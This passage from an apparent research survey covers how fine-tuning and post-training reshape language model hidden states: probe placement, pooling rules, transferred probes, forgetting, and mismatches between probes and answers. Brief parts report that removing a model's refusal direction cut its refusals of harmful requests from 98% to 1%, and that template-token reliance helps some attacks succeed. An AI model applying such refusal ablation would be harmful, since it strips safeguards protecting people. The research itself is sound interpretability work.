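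The best layer for the probe is also weak evidence of where adaptation changed the model. In SmolLM, PPO moved the best layer from 19 to 18 without changing the accuracy, probably because the two layers were nearly tied. In Llama, KTO moved it from 11 to 24. This larger shift shows where preferences are easiest to decode after training, but the weights responsible could be in any layer up to 24.

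Probe accuracy also did not track answer quality. On MT-Bench, a test in which another model grades conversations, Llama scored 6.33 before training and 6.31 after KTO, despite the 11.4-point rise in probe accuracy. Qwen had nearly the same probe accuracy after DPO as after ORPO, but scored 7.39 on MT-Bench after DPO and 5.41 after ORPO.

### Better answers with the same probe accuracy

The opposite can also happen. In *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail*, Yoshida, Kudo and colleagues (2026) studied models that answer questions about images. These models have a vision encoder, which turns parts of the image into vectors, and a language model, which processes those vectors together with the question. The researchers generated simple diagrams of labelled nodes joined by arrows and tested 11 properties, including a node's colour and an arrow's direction.

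Qwen3-VL 8B named the colour of a node correctly 95.5% of the time but the direction of an arrow only 53.9%, where guessing gives 50%. Linear probes could still decode the direction from the model's hidden states, most clearly at the words in the question that name the two nodes. In March 2026, Yoshida and colleagues reported the effects of fine-tuning the model on 4,900 diagram questions with rank-4 LoRA.

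| Question | Chance | Before | Language model tuned | Both parts tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrow direction | 50.0 | 53.9 | 70.8 | 72.7 |
| Number of incoming arrows | 20.0 | 53.7 | 71.1 | 63.8 |
| Number of outgoing arrows | 20.0 | 40.6 | 66.0 | 68.3 |
| Path through a third node | 50.0 | 55.9 | 59.1 | 68.0 |

Yoshida and colleagues then repeated the probing after fine-tuning and found that the layer profiles, and the image regions where probes did well, were largely unchanged. When they tuned only the language model, the vision encoder's output stayed the same, so the 16.9-point gain on arrow direction could not have come from better visual features. They suggest that fine-tuning mainly taught the model to use information it already had.

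The question format gives another reason to expect this. The model had to answer "forward" or "backward" when asked about the edge between node A and node B, and it may not have learned which direction counted as forward. Fine-tuning on labelled examples would teach it the convention. A probe learns the convention from its own training labels, so this ambiguity doesn't affect its results before or after fine-tuning.

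Yoshida and colleagues also acknowledge that their probes may have missed a real change in the hidden states. LoRA might have altered nonlinear features, which a linear probe cannot detect, or the later steps that turn hidden states into an answer. Their layer profiles are also limited because they score each layer only by its most accurate position. An improvement at other positions would not affect that score, although their maps of accuracy by position could reveal it.

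### Changes in properties that nobody probes

Even perfect probes would cover only the properties they test. If adaptation adds a vector $\delta$ to a hidden state and $W\delta = 0$, a linear probe with weights $W$ gives the same output. A probe for 45 part-of-speech tags depends on at most 44 independent directions, because only the differences between the tags' scores affect the probabilities. In a hidden state of 768 numbers, this leaves at least 724 independent directions in which adaptation could change the hidden state without affecting the probe's probabilities. Adding probes covers more directions, but each probe covers only what helps predict its own labels. Merchant and colleagues note, about their own results, that supervised probes "can learn to ignore everything else".

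Their parsing model, for example, improved most clearly in syntax, which several of the probes tested. The MNLI model had also learned a new task, but none of the probes tested whether one sentence implies another. The small differences in its column show that its linguistic labels remained decodable, but reveal very little about how much the model changed overall. Ranking the three tasks by their effect on BERT from this table would partly measure how closely each task resembles the probing suite.

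A simple improvement is to add the adaptation task to the probed properties. *Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place* does this by training a classifier for the fine-tuning task on each layer's averaged hidden states, before and after fine-tuning. The classifier's performance improved substantially in the upper half of XLNet's layers but changed less in ELECTRA, another relative of BERT. Durrani and colleagues also found the steepest loss of linguistic information in the upper half of XLNet, and probes for parts of speech alone would have shown only that loss.

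## Which token the probe reads

A probe for a property of a whole sentence needs a rule for turning the hidden states of many tokens into one vector. Merchant and colleagues' edge probes avoided most of this choice, because their labels belonged to particular words or spans. The usual rules for whole sentences, known as pooling, are weighted averages of the hidden states $h_{l,i}$ at layer $l$:

$$s_l = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, h_{l,i}, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i = 1.$$

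CLS pooling, named after BERT's classification token, gives the first token a weight of 1 and ignores the rest. Mean pooling gives each of the $n$ tokens a weight of $1/n$. A researcher can also average only the tokens in a chosen span or, in models that process text from left to right, use only the last token.

Attention also computes weighted sums across tokens, so adaptation can change which tokens hold a piece of information without adding any to the layer as a whole. Suppose two words in a sentence have been swapped, and a base model encodes the swap in the hidden states of those words but not in that of the classification token. Fine-tuning then changes an attention head in layer 11 so that the classification token attends to swapped words. A probe on the classification token at layer 11 might improve from 50% to 85%, while a probe on the mean of the hidden states scores 85% both times.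 Someone who trained only the first probe would wrongly report that the model had learned about word order during fine-tuning.

### Three encoders under two pooling rules

Mosbach and colleagues used both rules on BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, a BERT variant that uses the same weights at every layer. They fine-tuned each model separately on SQuAD and on three GLUE tasks: CoLA (judging whether a sentence is grammatical), SST-2 (whether a film review is positive) and RTE (whether one text implies another). They then used linear probes to test every layer for three properties: whether two adjacent words had been swapped (bigram shift), whether the two clauses of a sentence had been swapped (coordination inversion), and whether a noun or verb had been replaced with an ill-fitting one (odd man out).

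Probing three architectures, each in five versions, at 13 layers with two pooling rules takes 390 probes per property. The paper reports 390 probes in total, which seems to cover only one property. Covering all three properties would take 1,170.

The table gives changes in accuracy from the base model, in points, averaged over layers 7 to 12. Most changes in layers 0 to 6 were below one point.

| Fine-tuning task, property | BERT, CLS | BERT, mean | RoBERTa, CLS | RoBERTa, mean | ALBERT, CLS | ALBERT, mean |
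|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA, word order | +4.73 | +1.45 | +5.35 | +1.74 | +3.39 | +0.66 |
| CoLA, clause order | +1.90 | +0.29 | +1.84 | +0.02 | −1.53 | −1.19 |
| RTE, clause order | −0.36 | +0.13 | +3.27 | −0.48 | −0.44 | −0.38 |
| SST-2, word order | −4.63 | −3.24 | −7.22 | −4.87 | −5.15 | −2.73 |
| SST-2, clause order | −1.15 | −0.85 | −0.63 | −3.83 | −2.87 | −1.53 |
| SST-2, odd word | −1.28 | −1.09 | −2.40 | −3.61 | −2.75 | −2.82 |
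| SQuAD, word order | −1.50 | −1.66 | −4.33 | −3.09 | −3.46 | −3.11 |

In the first row, the probes became better at detecting swapped words after fine-tuning on CoLA, a task that rewards sensitivity to grammar. But about two thirds of the gain disappears under mean pooling in BERT and RoBERTa, and four fifths in ALBERT, so the first row alone overstates the evidence that fine-tuning taught the models syntax.

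The shrinking gain is not decisive by itself, because averaging would dilute anything new that appeared only at the classification token. A better test is to compare that token after fine-tuning with the mean before it. If fine-tuning had made word order more decodable than it was anywhere in the base model, we would expect

$$a_l^{\text{CLS}}(f_{\text{adapted}}) > a_l^{\text{mean}}(f_{\text{base}}).$$

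Mosbach and colleagues found that a linear probe rarely did better on the fine-tuned model's classification token than on the base model's averaged hidden states.

The gains of 1.45 and 1.74 points may still reflect some learning. The standard test sets have 10,000 sentences, so the sampling error of a difference at one layer is at most about 0.7 points, which probably isn't enough to explain the gains. Mosbach and colleagues treat the gains as negligible, but they don't report how much these probes' results vary across fine-tuning runs.

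### Why the classification token gains most

The CoLA classifier takes only the first token's top-layer hidden state as input, so the other tokens' top-layer states don't affect the training loss. Any information the classifier needs from those tokens must reach the first token through attention, so training strongly encourages the model to gather information there.

RoBERTa's first token had the most room to improve with fine-tuning because RoBERTa, unlike BERT and ALBERT, had no sentence-level task in pretraining. Before fine-tuning, the probe predicted clause order poorly from that token. After fine-tuning on RTE, the probe's accuracy on clause order rose by 3.27 points at the first token but fell by 0.48 points under mean pooling.

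Mohebbi, Modarressi and Pilehvar (2021), in *Exploring the Role of BERT Token Representations to Explain Sentence Probing Results*, help to explain why the mean already worked so well in the base model. They trained probes on the mean of BERT's hidden states, leaving out the classification token, and used gradients to estimate how much each token contributed to the probe's answer. When they swapped two adjacent words, those words' contributions rose sharply. The hidden states of the swapped words also changed much more between the original and altered sentences than those of the other words, and the size of the change followed the probe's accuracy from layer to layer.

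Part of that change could reflect the words' new positions. The clause-order experiment separates the two effects better. Turning "the glass broke and I cut myself" into "I cut myself and the glass broke" moves nearly every word, yet the hidden state of "and" changed substantially while those of the other words hardly changed. Base BERT therefore seems to represent both kinds of disorder in the hidden states of a few specific words. Mean pooling always includes those words, while CLS pooling captures the information only if attention has already copied it to the first token.

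Mosbach and colleagues looked for such copying in the attention patterns. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on CoLA in two ways, once with the classifier on the first token and once with it on the mean of all tokens. They then measured the entropy of the first token's attention weights $a_i$:

$$H = -\sum_i a_i \log_2 a_i.$$

Equal attention to ten tokens has an entropy of 3.32 bits. A head that puts 90% of its attention on one token and spreads the rest evenly has an entropy of 0.79 bits. Fine-tuning through the first token raised the average entropy considerably in the last three layers. Fine-tuning through the mean changed it little, and lowered it in the last layer. The change was also largest at the first token in layers 11 and 12 when measured by earth mover's distance, which reflects how much attention weight has to move, and how far, to turn one pattern into another.

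We would expect this result if the first token had learned to gather information from more of the sentence. The result doesn't prove that it did, because attention weights are an imperfect guide to what a head passes on, and the test covered only one model and one task. Fine-tuning through the mean is still a useful control, because the model learned from the same sentences and labels but with less pressure to gather information in the first token.

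### Losses that remain under both rules

SST-2 training lowered word-order accuracy in all three models under both first-token and mean pooling, by as much as 7.22 points at RoBERTa's first token. Information moving from the first token to other tokens cannot explain the whole loss, because it would still contribute to the mean. Mosbach and colleagues do not determine whether the information is gone or only harder for a linear probe to use.

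CLS pooling can also hide a loss. After fine-tuning on SST-2, RoBERTa's clause-order accuracy fell by 3.83 points under mean pooling but by only 0.63 points at the first token (CLS), which held little clause-order information before fine-tuning.

Mosbach and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning on SST-2 had changed the models more deeply than fine-tuning on CoLA. They attached the original word-prediction layer to each fine-tuned model and measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting words. Perplexity rose after both tasks but more after SST-2, which matches the drops in probing performance. By replacing the top layers with their pretrained versions, they traced the increase to the last few layers for both tasks.

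Perplexity has two weaknesses as a check. The original prediction layer was trained on hidden states in their old arrangement, so rearranging them would raise perplexity even if a newly trained layer could still predict the words. The SST-2 models also trained for longer, with about 2,100 weight updates by the paper's settings compared with about 800 for the CoLA models, which could account for some of the gap.

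### The best layer depends on the pooling rule

The choice of token can change where a layer profile peaks as well as how high. Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Between the Layers*, probed 25 pretrained models on 13 datasets. The best layer was in the early part of the network in 61.1% of runs with mean pooling, and in the late part in 66.8% of runs with CLS pooling. These percentages combine different models and tasks, so they don't isolate the effect of pooling, but they fit the account above, in which individual words can carry the relevant evidence in early layers while the first token receives it only in later ones. A report that a property "is at layer 11" may therefore describe only the layer where the property reaches the chosen token.

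In models that process text from left to right, the first token is nearly useless for probing a property of the text. *PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026) compared 19 pooling rules on three such models and 17 concepts, including hedging and academic tone, while holding the texts and layers fixed. The first-token rules did poorly throughout. The popular last-token rule had an average AUROC (the chance that a probe scores a positive example above a negative one) of 0.764, against 0.780 for the best rule. The gap was larger on moderately difficult concepts, between 0.042 and 0.113. These differences arose in frozen models, so a study could find a change of similar size just by pooling the base and adapted models differently.

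### Template tokens in chat models

Chat software wraps each message in a template of fixed tokens that mark where each turn begins and ends. Some of these tokens come between the user's text and the model's answer, so a probe on "the last token of the prompt" usually reads a template token rather than one the user wrote.

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) used a crosscoder to compare the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B at layer 13, in the middle of the network. A crosscoder describes the hidden states of both models with one shared list of features and learns a separate vector for each feature in each model. A feature whose vector is close to zero in the base model is a candidate for something that chat training introduced. About 40% of these chat-only features were active mainly on template tokens.

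They then tested whether the template tokens mattered for the answers. At layer 13 they used the chat model's hidden states for template tokens and the base model's for all other tokens, then ran the chat model's remaining layers on the mixture. This brought the predictions at least as close to the chat model's as adding the more chat-specific half of their selected features, which had closed about 50% of the gap over the first words of the answer. A substantial gap remained, so template tokens hold much, but not all, of what chat training changed in this small model.

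The experiment locates the change among tokens but not among layers. The responsible weight changes could affect how the chat model's lower layers process the user's text, with the template tokens only collecting the result.

Other work points to the same tokens. Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025) found in *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?* that safety decisions in a range of chat models rely too heavily on information gathered in the template region, which helps explain why some attacks succeed. In *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues compared the last token of the user's instruction with the last token of the whole prompt. To separate harmfulness from refusal, they used harmful requests that a model accepts and harmless ones that it refuses. The hidden states at the end of the instruction grouped by whether the request was harmful, while those at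 the end of the prompt grouped by whether the model would refuse.

A probe trained to separate typical harmful requests from harmless ones could thus detect harmfulness at one token and refusal a few tokens later. *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* focuses on chat models and does not trace how the two became separate during training. But if post-training made a model refuse more consistently, a probe on the final template token might become more accurate even though the model's representation of harm had not changed.

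The pattern also depends on what the model learns. *KV-Cache Patching* (Loos and Eberle, 2026) trained three chat models on 12 narrow tasks with LoRA, then exchanged the stored attention vectors of earlier tokens between each fine-tuned model and its starting model. Habits such as always answering in German generally transferred with these vectors. Tendencies such as giving bad advice generally transferred too, but to a lesser degree, and skills such as extracting structured records mostly did not. The effect was concentrated at a few tokens in the system prompt (the standing instructions before the user's message) and the template, which were identical in every training example. Higher learning rates and full fine-tuning made the models less dependent on the stored vectors, so the result may not apply to ordinary post-training.

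Narrow training can leave traces even at the start of unrelated text. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, averaged the difference between fine-tuned and original hidden states over the first five tokens of 10,000 web texts. They could often identify the subject of the training from that average. Broad chat training left little or no trace.

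A probe retrained on one of those tokens would miss this kind of shift. If adaptation adds the same vector $\delta$ to every example, the probe's bias can absorb it, since $W(h+\delta)+b = Wh+(b+W\delta)$. With mean pooling, a shift of $\delta$ on the first five tokens adds $5\delta/n$ to the mean of an $n$-token text, which is larger for shorter texts. Adaptation could then make text length, and any property correlated with it, easier to decode.

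### What to report about tokens

To make a before-and-after layer profile interpretable, a study should report the following about its tokens.

- **The exact tokens.** "Mean pooling" is ambiguous, since Mosbach and colleagues averaged all the hidden states and Mohebbi and colleagues left out the classification token.
- **The input format for each model.** If the chat model receives a template and the base model receives plain text, the difference combines the effects of format and training. Giving both the same template keeps the input fixed, but the base model may have had little training on those tokens, so a low score there could reflect an unfamiliar format.
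- **The token that adaptation itself used.** A classifier on the first token makes gains at that token likely, whatever else changes.
- **The rule for training and for testing the probe.** *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) found that a direction fitted at the last token worked less well when applied to every token, which does not mean that those tokens lacked the information.
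- **Full profiles for both models under at least two rules.** For encoders, these should include the first token and the mean. For chat models, they should include the user's text and the final template token, a distinction that *Represented but misread* also draws. *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026) plots every layer under five rules, and the alternatives that rival the last token on one dataset often fall behind it on another.

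## Whether information was lost, moved or no longer read out

A retrained probe can adjust to rearranged hidden states, so a stable score doesn't show whether adaptation rearranged a layer or left it alone. Researchers can distinguish these cases with a transferred probe, which they train on the base model, freeze, and test on the adapted model's hidden states. If adaptation turns every hidden state $h$ into $Mh$, a transferred probe with weights $W$ computes $WMh$, which equals $Wh$ only if $M$ preserves the directions the probe uses.

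The test makes sense because the adapted model starts from the base model's weights, so the two models' hidden states initially have the same coordinates. If the models had been pretrained from different random weights, they would have no common coordinates, and a probe trained on one would usually fail on the other even if both represented the property equally well.

### Four scores instead of two

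Here are invented accuracies for a yes-or-no property at layer 11.

| Probe trained on | Tested on base model | Tested on adapted model |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 90 | 60 |
| Adapted model | 61 | 89 |

With only retrained probes, a study would show scores of 90 before adaptation and 89 after, and nothing would appear to have changed. The transferred probe's score of 60 suggests that the information is still there but that the direction encoding it has moved. If the transferred probe had scored 55 and the retrained one 57, the property would have been lost, at least to linear probes, though an MLP might still decode it.

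A simple model shows how large such a move would be. Suppose the two classes lie at distances $+m$ and $-m$ along one direction, with random variation of standard deviation 1 in every direction. A probe whose direction is off by an angle $\theta$ then has an accuracy of

$$\Phi(m\cos\theta),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. An accuracy of 90% means $m = 1.28$, and a fall to 60% corresponds to a rotation of about 79 degrees. With $m = 4$, however, a rotation of 60 degrees lowers accuracy only from almost 100% to 97.7%. When the classes are far apart, a transferred probe can keep working after a large rotation, so good transfer is weak evidence that the direction stayed in place. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports this combination in models trained by distillation, which means learning from a stronger model's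 outputs.

The drop to 60% accuracy could also have a more trivial cause, a uniform shift in the hidden states. If adaptation moves them all by 2.1 standard deviations along the probe's direction, accuracy falls from 90% to 60% without any rotation, because the old threshold is now in the wrong place. Subtracting each model's mean hidden state removes this effect, as does using a score such as AUROC, which depends only on how the probe ranks the examples.

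The remaining cell, for a probe trained on the adapted model and tested on the base model, helps to identify partial losses. Suppose that, in a version of the simple model above, the base model encodes the property through two equally useful, independent cues, and fine-tuning replaces one with noise. The base probe scores 90% on the base model but 74% on the adapted one, because it still gives half its weight to the noise. A probe trained on the adapted model uses only the surviving cue and scores 82% on both models. A rotation in the simple model would instead harm transfer equally in both directions.

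### Truth transfers better than refusal

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, tested transferred probes on Llama-3.1-8B, its instruction-tuned version (Instruct), and a version given only supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate example conversations. The probe's weight vector was the average hidden state for true statements minus the average for false ones. They trained the probe on five of six sets of statements and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each set.

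| Test statements | Base probe on base | Instruct probe on Instruct | Base probe on Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and countries | 81.1 | 94.7 | 95.9 |
| Spanish–English translations | 97.2 | 95.2 | 98.9 |
| Inventors | 92.7 | 88.7 | 92.2 |
| Animal classes | 97.2 | 98.8 | 96.5 |
| Chemical symbols | 92.0 | 96.2 | 95.1 |
| Assorted facts | 77.1 | 82.5 | 80.9 |

The transferred probe came within four points of the Instruct model's own probe on every set and beat it on three. Retraining the probe doesn't guarantee a better score here, because a difference of averages isn't chosen to maximise accuracy and the test statements come from a new topic. On cities, the transferred probe scored almost 15 points higher on the Instruct model than on the base model. Post-training seems to have made true and false statements about cities easier to separate along a direction that already existed.

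Du and colleagues also computed a refusal direction, the average hidden state for harmful requests minus the average for harmless ones. The base model's direction had very little in common with those of the two post-trained models. To test whether the directions transferred between models, they removed them from or added them to the hidden states and counted how many answers began with a refusal. Removing the Instruct model's own direction cut its refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 1%, but removing the base model's cut them only to 95%. Adding the Instruct model's own direction made it refuse every harmless request, while adding the base model's made it refuse 8%.

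They concluded that the refusal direction has limited transfer from base to post-trained models. The SFT version fits this conclusion less well, because adding the base direction raised its refusals of harmless requests from 1% to 85%. It is also doubtful that the base direction represents refusal. The base model refused only 21% of the harmful requests, so the difference between its two averages may mostly represent harmfulness. Zhao, Huang and colleagues found that chat models encode harmfulness separately from refusal. If the base direction mostly represents harmfulness, post-training may have added a refusal direction rather than moved an existing one.

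In the same paper, Du and colleagues found an asymmetry in factual knowledge. Hidden states from the base model almost always worked when inserted into the post-trained model, but insertion in the other direction often failed. This fits their view that post-training keeps the old representations of facts and adds new ones that the base model cannot use.

### Forgetting in the output and in the hidden states

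Researchers in continual learning, where a network learns several tasks in sequence, usually measure forgetting by how much worse the network does on an old task after training on a new one. In *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning*, Davari, Asadi and colleagues (2022) use a simple example to show that performance can drop without any loss of information. If a network has a separate output layer for each task, shuffling the order of the features that enter those layers makes every old output layer fail, although the features contain the same information as before.

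They therefore defined representation forgetting as the drop in a retrained linear probe's accuracy on the old task. In one experiment, an image network learned half the classes of a standard dataset and then the other half. Its accuracy on the first half fell from about 85% to 63.6%. The accuracy of a probe retrained on its top block fell only from 85.8% to 80.1%, and that of probes on the lower blocks changed by less than 1.3 points. The old output layer is much like a transferred probe here, because it applies a fixed classifier to changed features. Training a new classifier on those features therefore recovered about three quarters of the accuracy lost at the output.

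The choice of measure can also affect which networks seem to forget. After a sequence of ten tasks, a standard network classified the first task's images with 20.8% accuracy and a much wider one with 21.2%, so width seemed to make no difference. But retrained probes scored 64.8% on the standard network and 70.5% on the wider one.

High probe accuracy after later training does not prove that the network retained anything, because features learned for other tasks can also help with the old one. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) controls for this when testing methods that make a classifier forget one class. Several of the methods reduce the classifier's accuracy on that class to zero, but a linear probe still recovers it. A probe also reached 45.1% on the forgotten class in a network retrained without that class, so only recovery beyond that level is evidence of incomplete forgetting.

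*Lost or Hidden?* (2026) applies a linear map to the later network's features before giving them to the old probe, a compromise between transferring the probe unchanged and retraining it. In image networks trained on two tasks, the map restored most of the old probe's accuracy, but it restored all of it for only one of the training methods. Most of the apparent loss was therefore a rearrangement that a linear map could undo. The rest could be a real loss or a change too complicated for such a map.

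### Capabilities that further training revives

How quickly a model relearns a skill can also show whether part of the skill survived. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, used this test on small transformers trained to count letters in artificial strings. They fine-tuned the models to count the letter b on strings that always had one more b than a. If a model had rarely counted b in pretraining, it could do well by still counting a and adding one.

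The evidence suggests that this is what such models learned. They did well on the new task only when the one-letter difference was present. A linear probe could still decode the number of a's from their hidden states, and its accuracy rose through the layers much as it had before fine-tuning. With a low learning rate, removing only 5 to 15 neurons restored the ability to count a's. Jain and colleagues call the small added computation a wrapper, since it changes the output without removing the skill underneath. With a learning rate ten times higher, probe accuracy fell, so the skill was not always preserved.

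Jain and colleagues then trained slightly more realistic models to write children's stories and fine-tuned them to avoid plot twists. Probes could still detect twists in the hidden states, especially after fine-tuning at the lower learning rate. When the researchers retrained the models to write twists, the loss fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level that models pretrained without twists never reached.

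The counts of actual twists are weaker evidence. Two of the three fine-tuning procedures had not suppressed twists properly, leaving them in 31% to 69% of stories. The third reduced them to 12%, the same as in the control model. After 30 steps of retraining, the share rose to 56% in the fine-tuned model (at the higher rate) and 31% in the control. Nearly all the percentages in this experiment are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests each is based on 16 stories. If so, the 25-point difference has a standard error of about 17 points.

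### Fast suppression and slow drift

Whether fine-tuning erases a representation may depend on how long the fine-tuning lasts. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, trained transformers on an artificial grammar in which each symbol can be expanded in several equivalent ways. They then deleted half of these rules and continued training on text that used only the other half. The models soon stopped generating text that used the deleted rules. But when a deleted expansion appeared in the context, they still represented it almost exactly like its permitted equivalents and could use it to predict what came next. Both abilities declined only after orders of magnitude more training steps.

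Luo and colleagues traced the two stages to different kinds of weight change. Adam, the training algorithm they used, changes each weight by roughly the learning rate $\eta$ at every step. If the changes all have the same sign, a weight moves about $\eta t$ in $t$ steps. If the signs are random, the changes partly cancel and it moves about $\eta\sqrt{t}$. The number of steps needed to move a distance $D$ is therefore

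$$t_{\text{steady}} \approx \frac{D}{\eta}, \qquad t_{\text{random}} \approx \left(\frac{D}{\eta}\right)^2.$$

Tripling the learning rate should make a steady change three times as fast and a random drift nine times as fast. Luo and colleagues compared three learning rates and found that the suppression of deleted rules sped up in proportion to the learning rate, while the decay of their representations sped up in proportion to its square, whether measured by similarity or with linear probes. In another test, they changed the training loss so that it stopped pushing down rules that were already well suppressed. The representations still decayed on the same schedule, which suggests that random drift was destroying them rather than continued pressure against the rules.

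A transformer pretrained on English and French behaved similarly after fine-tuning on English alone. Well before step 100, the model had mostly stopped writing French, but its representations of French deteriorated only after step 100. Its ability to write French returned immediately if training on French resumed before the deterioration, but much less easily if it resumed afterwards. In two open code-writing models, this gap between the change in output and the change in representations appeared only in some cases.

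These results may partly explain why the BERT studies disagree. Durrani and colleagues found the largest losses of linguistic information after fine-tuning on the largest datasets, where the models probably received the most updates. The same probe on the same task may detect no loss after a short fine-tuning run but detect one after a much longer run. Studies should therefore report the learning rate and the number of updates, and preferably probe several checkpoints (saved copies of the model) during fine-tuning.

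### Saphra and Lopez's objection

Probing many checkpoints doesn't help if the scores hardly change. In *Understanding Learning Dynamics Of Language Models with SVCCA*, Saphra and Lopez (2018) trained an LSTM language model for 50 epochs (passes through the data) and fitted new classifiers to its hidden states after each one. The classifiers' scores for properties such as part of speech stayed fairly stable, while the model kept getting better at predicting words and its hidden states changed substantially. Saphra and Lopez concluded that these "diagnostic classifiers" are "ineffective for understanding learning dynamics". They suspected that a classifier with enough examples may just memorise each word's usual label, and compared hidden states directly instead.

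Their objection is strong when researchers retrain probes and report only accuracy. A new classifier at each checkpoint adapts to whatever has changed, and most words are easy to recognise throughout training. Voita and Titov's description length score might have revealed changes in how easily the classifiers learned. But flat scores can also be correct. The first measurement came after a full pass through 227 million tokens, and Saphra and Lopez's own method indicated that the model learns part of speech early. Later improvements in word prediction could have come from properties the classifiers didn't test.

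Transferring a probe between checkpoints addresses part of the objection, because the probe stays fixed while the model changes. If a probe is trained at epoch 5 and tested at epoch 20, a change in the relevant directions will usually lower its score. Some probes still work after a surprising amount of further training. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) trains probes on early pretraining checkpoints to forecast a model's benchmark performance. A probe from step 200,000 still had an AUROC of about 0.75 on the final checkpoint, while a second design based on LoRA fell from 0.67 to 0.56 on later checkpoints.

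A falling transfer score is ambiguous without a retrained probe for comparison, because the property may have moved or disappeared. The problem is worst early in pretraining, when hidden states change quickly and almost any old probe may fail. Researchers who use a frozen probe to measure something else risk the probe becoming less accurate as the model changes. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) uses one frozen probe across all versions of a model to measure how they represent the truth of statements after various kinds of fine-tuning. It checks the probe's accuracy on each fine-tuned model's own hidden states. Neither frozen nor retrained probes show whether the model's answers depend on the property, so the rest of Saphra and Lopez's objection stands.

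### When the answers do not match the hidden states

*Represented but misread*, a November 2026 study by Jochen Laubrock, compares probe results with models' own answers to test whether post-training changes what a model represents or its readout, the computation that turns hidden states into an answer. Six open-weight base models with 4 to 12 billion weights, and their post-trained versions, classified German texts (short chat messages, newspaper segments and textbook summaries) as written by a human or by an AI.

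Laubrock scored probes and answers on one scale. For each text, the model's answer was the log probability of "AI" minus that of "human". Sensitivity, written $d'$, measures how well this number ranks AI texts above human ones:

$$d' = \sqrt{2}\; z(\text{AUROC}),$$

where $z$ converts a probability to standard deviations of a normal distribution. A score of 0 is chance, an AUROC of 0.76 gives a $d'$ of 1, and a negative $d'$ means that the model ranks human texts as more AI-like than AI texts. A general preference for answering "human" does not affect $d'$, because it shifts every text equally.

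Linear probes at two thirds of the models' depth recovered the information easily, with a median $d'$ of 1.35 on the chats, 2.66 on the newspaper segments and 3.70 on the textbook summaries. Classifiers that counted words did about as well, so detecting it did not require any deep understanding of authorship. Yet the models' own answers were mostly near chance, and many were below it.

When both versions of each model got the same plain prompt, post-training lowered sensitivity ($d'$) by an average of 0.34 across the six model families (95% interval 0.11 to 0.56). For a model that starts at chance, this would lower the AUROC from 0.50 to about 0.41. Sensitivity fell in 14 of the 18 combinations of model and text type, but only 8 of them showed a fall with all three prompt wordings that Laubrock tried, so the average is a poor guide to any particular model. The result also describes how the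 models ranked the texts more than what they would have said, because in most conditions they gave nearly every text the same answer.

Transferred probes gave different results at different tokens. At the tokens of the text itself, moving a probe between the base and final versions lowered $d'$ by at most 0.15 at any depth, averaged over the models. Much of this stability is uninformative, because the probes on the textbook summaries had reached the highest measurable score in 89% of cases. On the chats, where scores had room to fall, the largest drop for any model was only 0.16.

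At the last token of the prompt, where the model forms its answer, the average loss was between 0.7 and 1.9 in the upper third of the network. Retrained probes recovered the information there, but in four of the six families they did worse on at least one text type after post-training. In Gemma 3 4B they lost 0.90 on the textbook summaries. Results were mixed in Apertus, and probes did not decline in OLMo 2. Post-training thus generally moved the information at the last token, and in some models it also made the information less decodable.

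### Two answers to the question of where

Laubrock used model stitching and activation patching to locate the change, mainly in OLMo 2 and Apertus, whose developers had released a checkpoint after each stage of training. In both models, the decline on the textbook summaries had occurred during supervised fine-tuning. Model stitching joins the lower layers of one checkpoint to the upper layers of another. Activation patching runs one checkpoint but replaces its hidden states for chosen tokens at one layer with those from another checkpoint. The table shows the results for Apertus, which has 32 layers, on the textbook summaries.

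| Version of Apertus | $d'$ of its answers |
|---|---|
| Base model | 0.43 |
| Fine-tuned model | −0.04 |
| First 8 layers base, remaining 24 fine-tuned | 0.59 |
| First 8 layers fine-tuned, remaining 24 base | −0.50 |
| Fine-tuned, with base states for the text at layer 16 | −0.11 |
| Fine-tuned, with base states after the text at layer 16 | 0.41 |
| Base, with fine-tuned states for the text at layer 16 | 0.43 |
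| Base, with fine-tuned states after the text at layer 16 | −0.42 |

Stitching points to the early layers. Eight base layers at the bottom were enough to restore the base model's sensitivity, and eight fine-tuned layers there were enough to remove it. In OLMo 2, the first six fine-tuned layers produced the whole decline. Patching at layer 16 points instead to the tokens after the text, which contain the question and the answer cue. Replacing the hidden states of the text itself had almost no effect.

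These findings are compatible, because stitching identifies weights and patching identifies the hidden states that carry their effect. The weights of an early layer act on every token, including those of the question. By the middle of the network, the states of the question and the answer cue already contain information from the text, so changing the text's states there has little effect. At lower layers, Laubrock found that the text's states carried between 22% and 64% of the difference in Apertus, depending on the layer and the direction of the swap, but none of it in OLMo 2 at any layer tested.

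Some stitched models also scored outside the range of their two parents. The version of Apertus with eight fine-tuned layers at the bottom scored −0.50, well below both, and the version with a single fine-tuned layer scored 0.73, well above both. Joining layers that were not trained together may have effects of its own, particularly when the answers are close to chance. On the chats, using the base model's early layers again removed most or all of the effect of fine-tuning, but using the first eight fine-tuned layers did not reproduce it. It is therefore reasonable to say that the weights that matter in two models are in the early layers, but this doesn't identify where the judgment is computed.

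### A case in which post-training repaired the answers

The German texts are private or under copyright, so Laubrock repeated the main analyses on public data. The models judged whether negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China," were true. The highest measurable $d'$ was 4.54.

| Model | Probe, base | Probe, final | Answers, base | Answers, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
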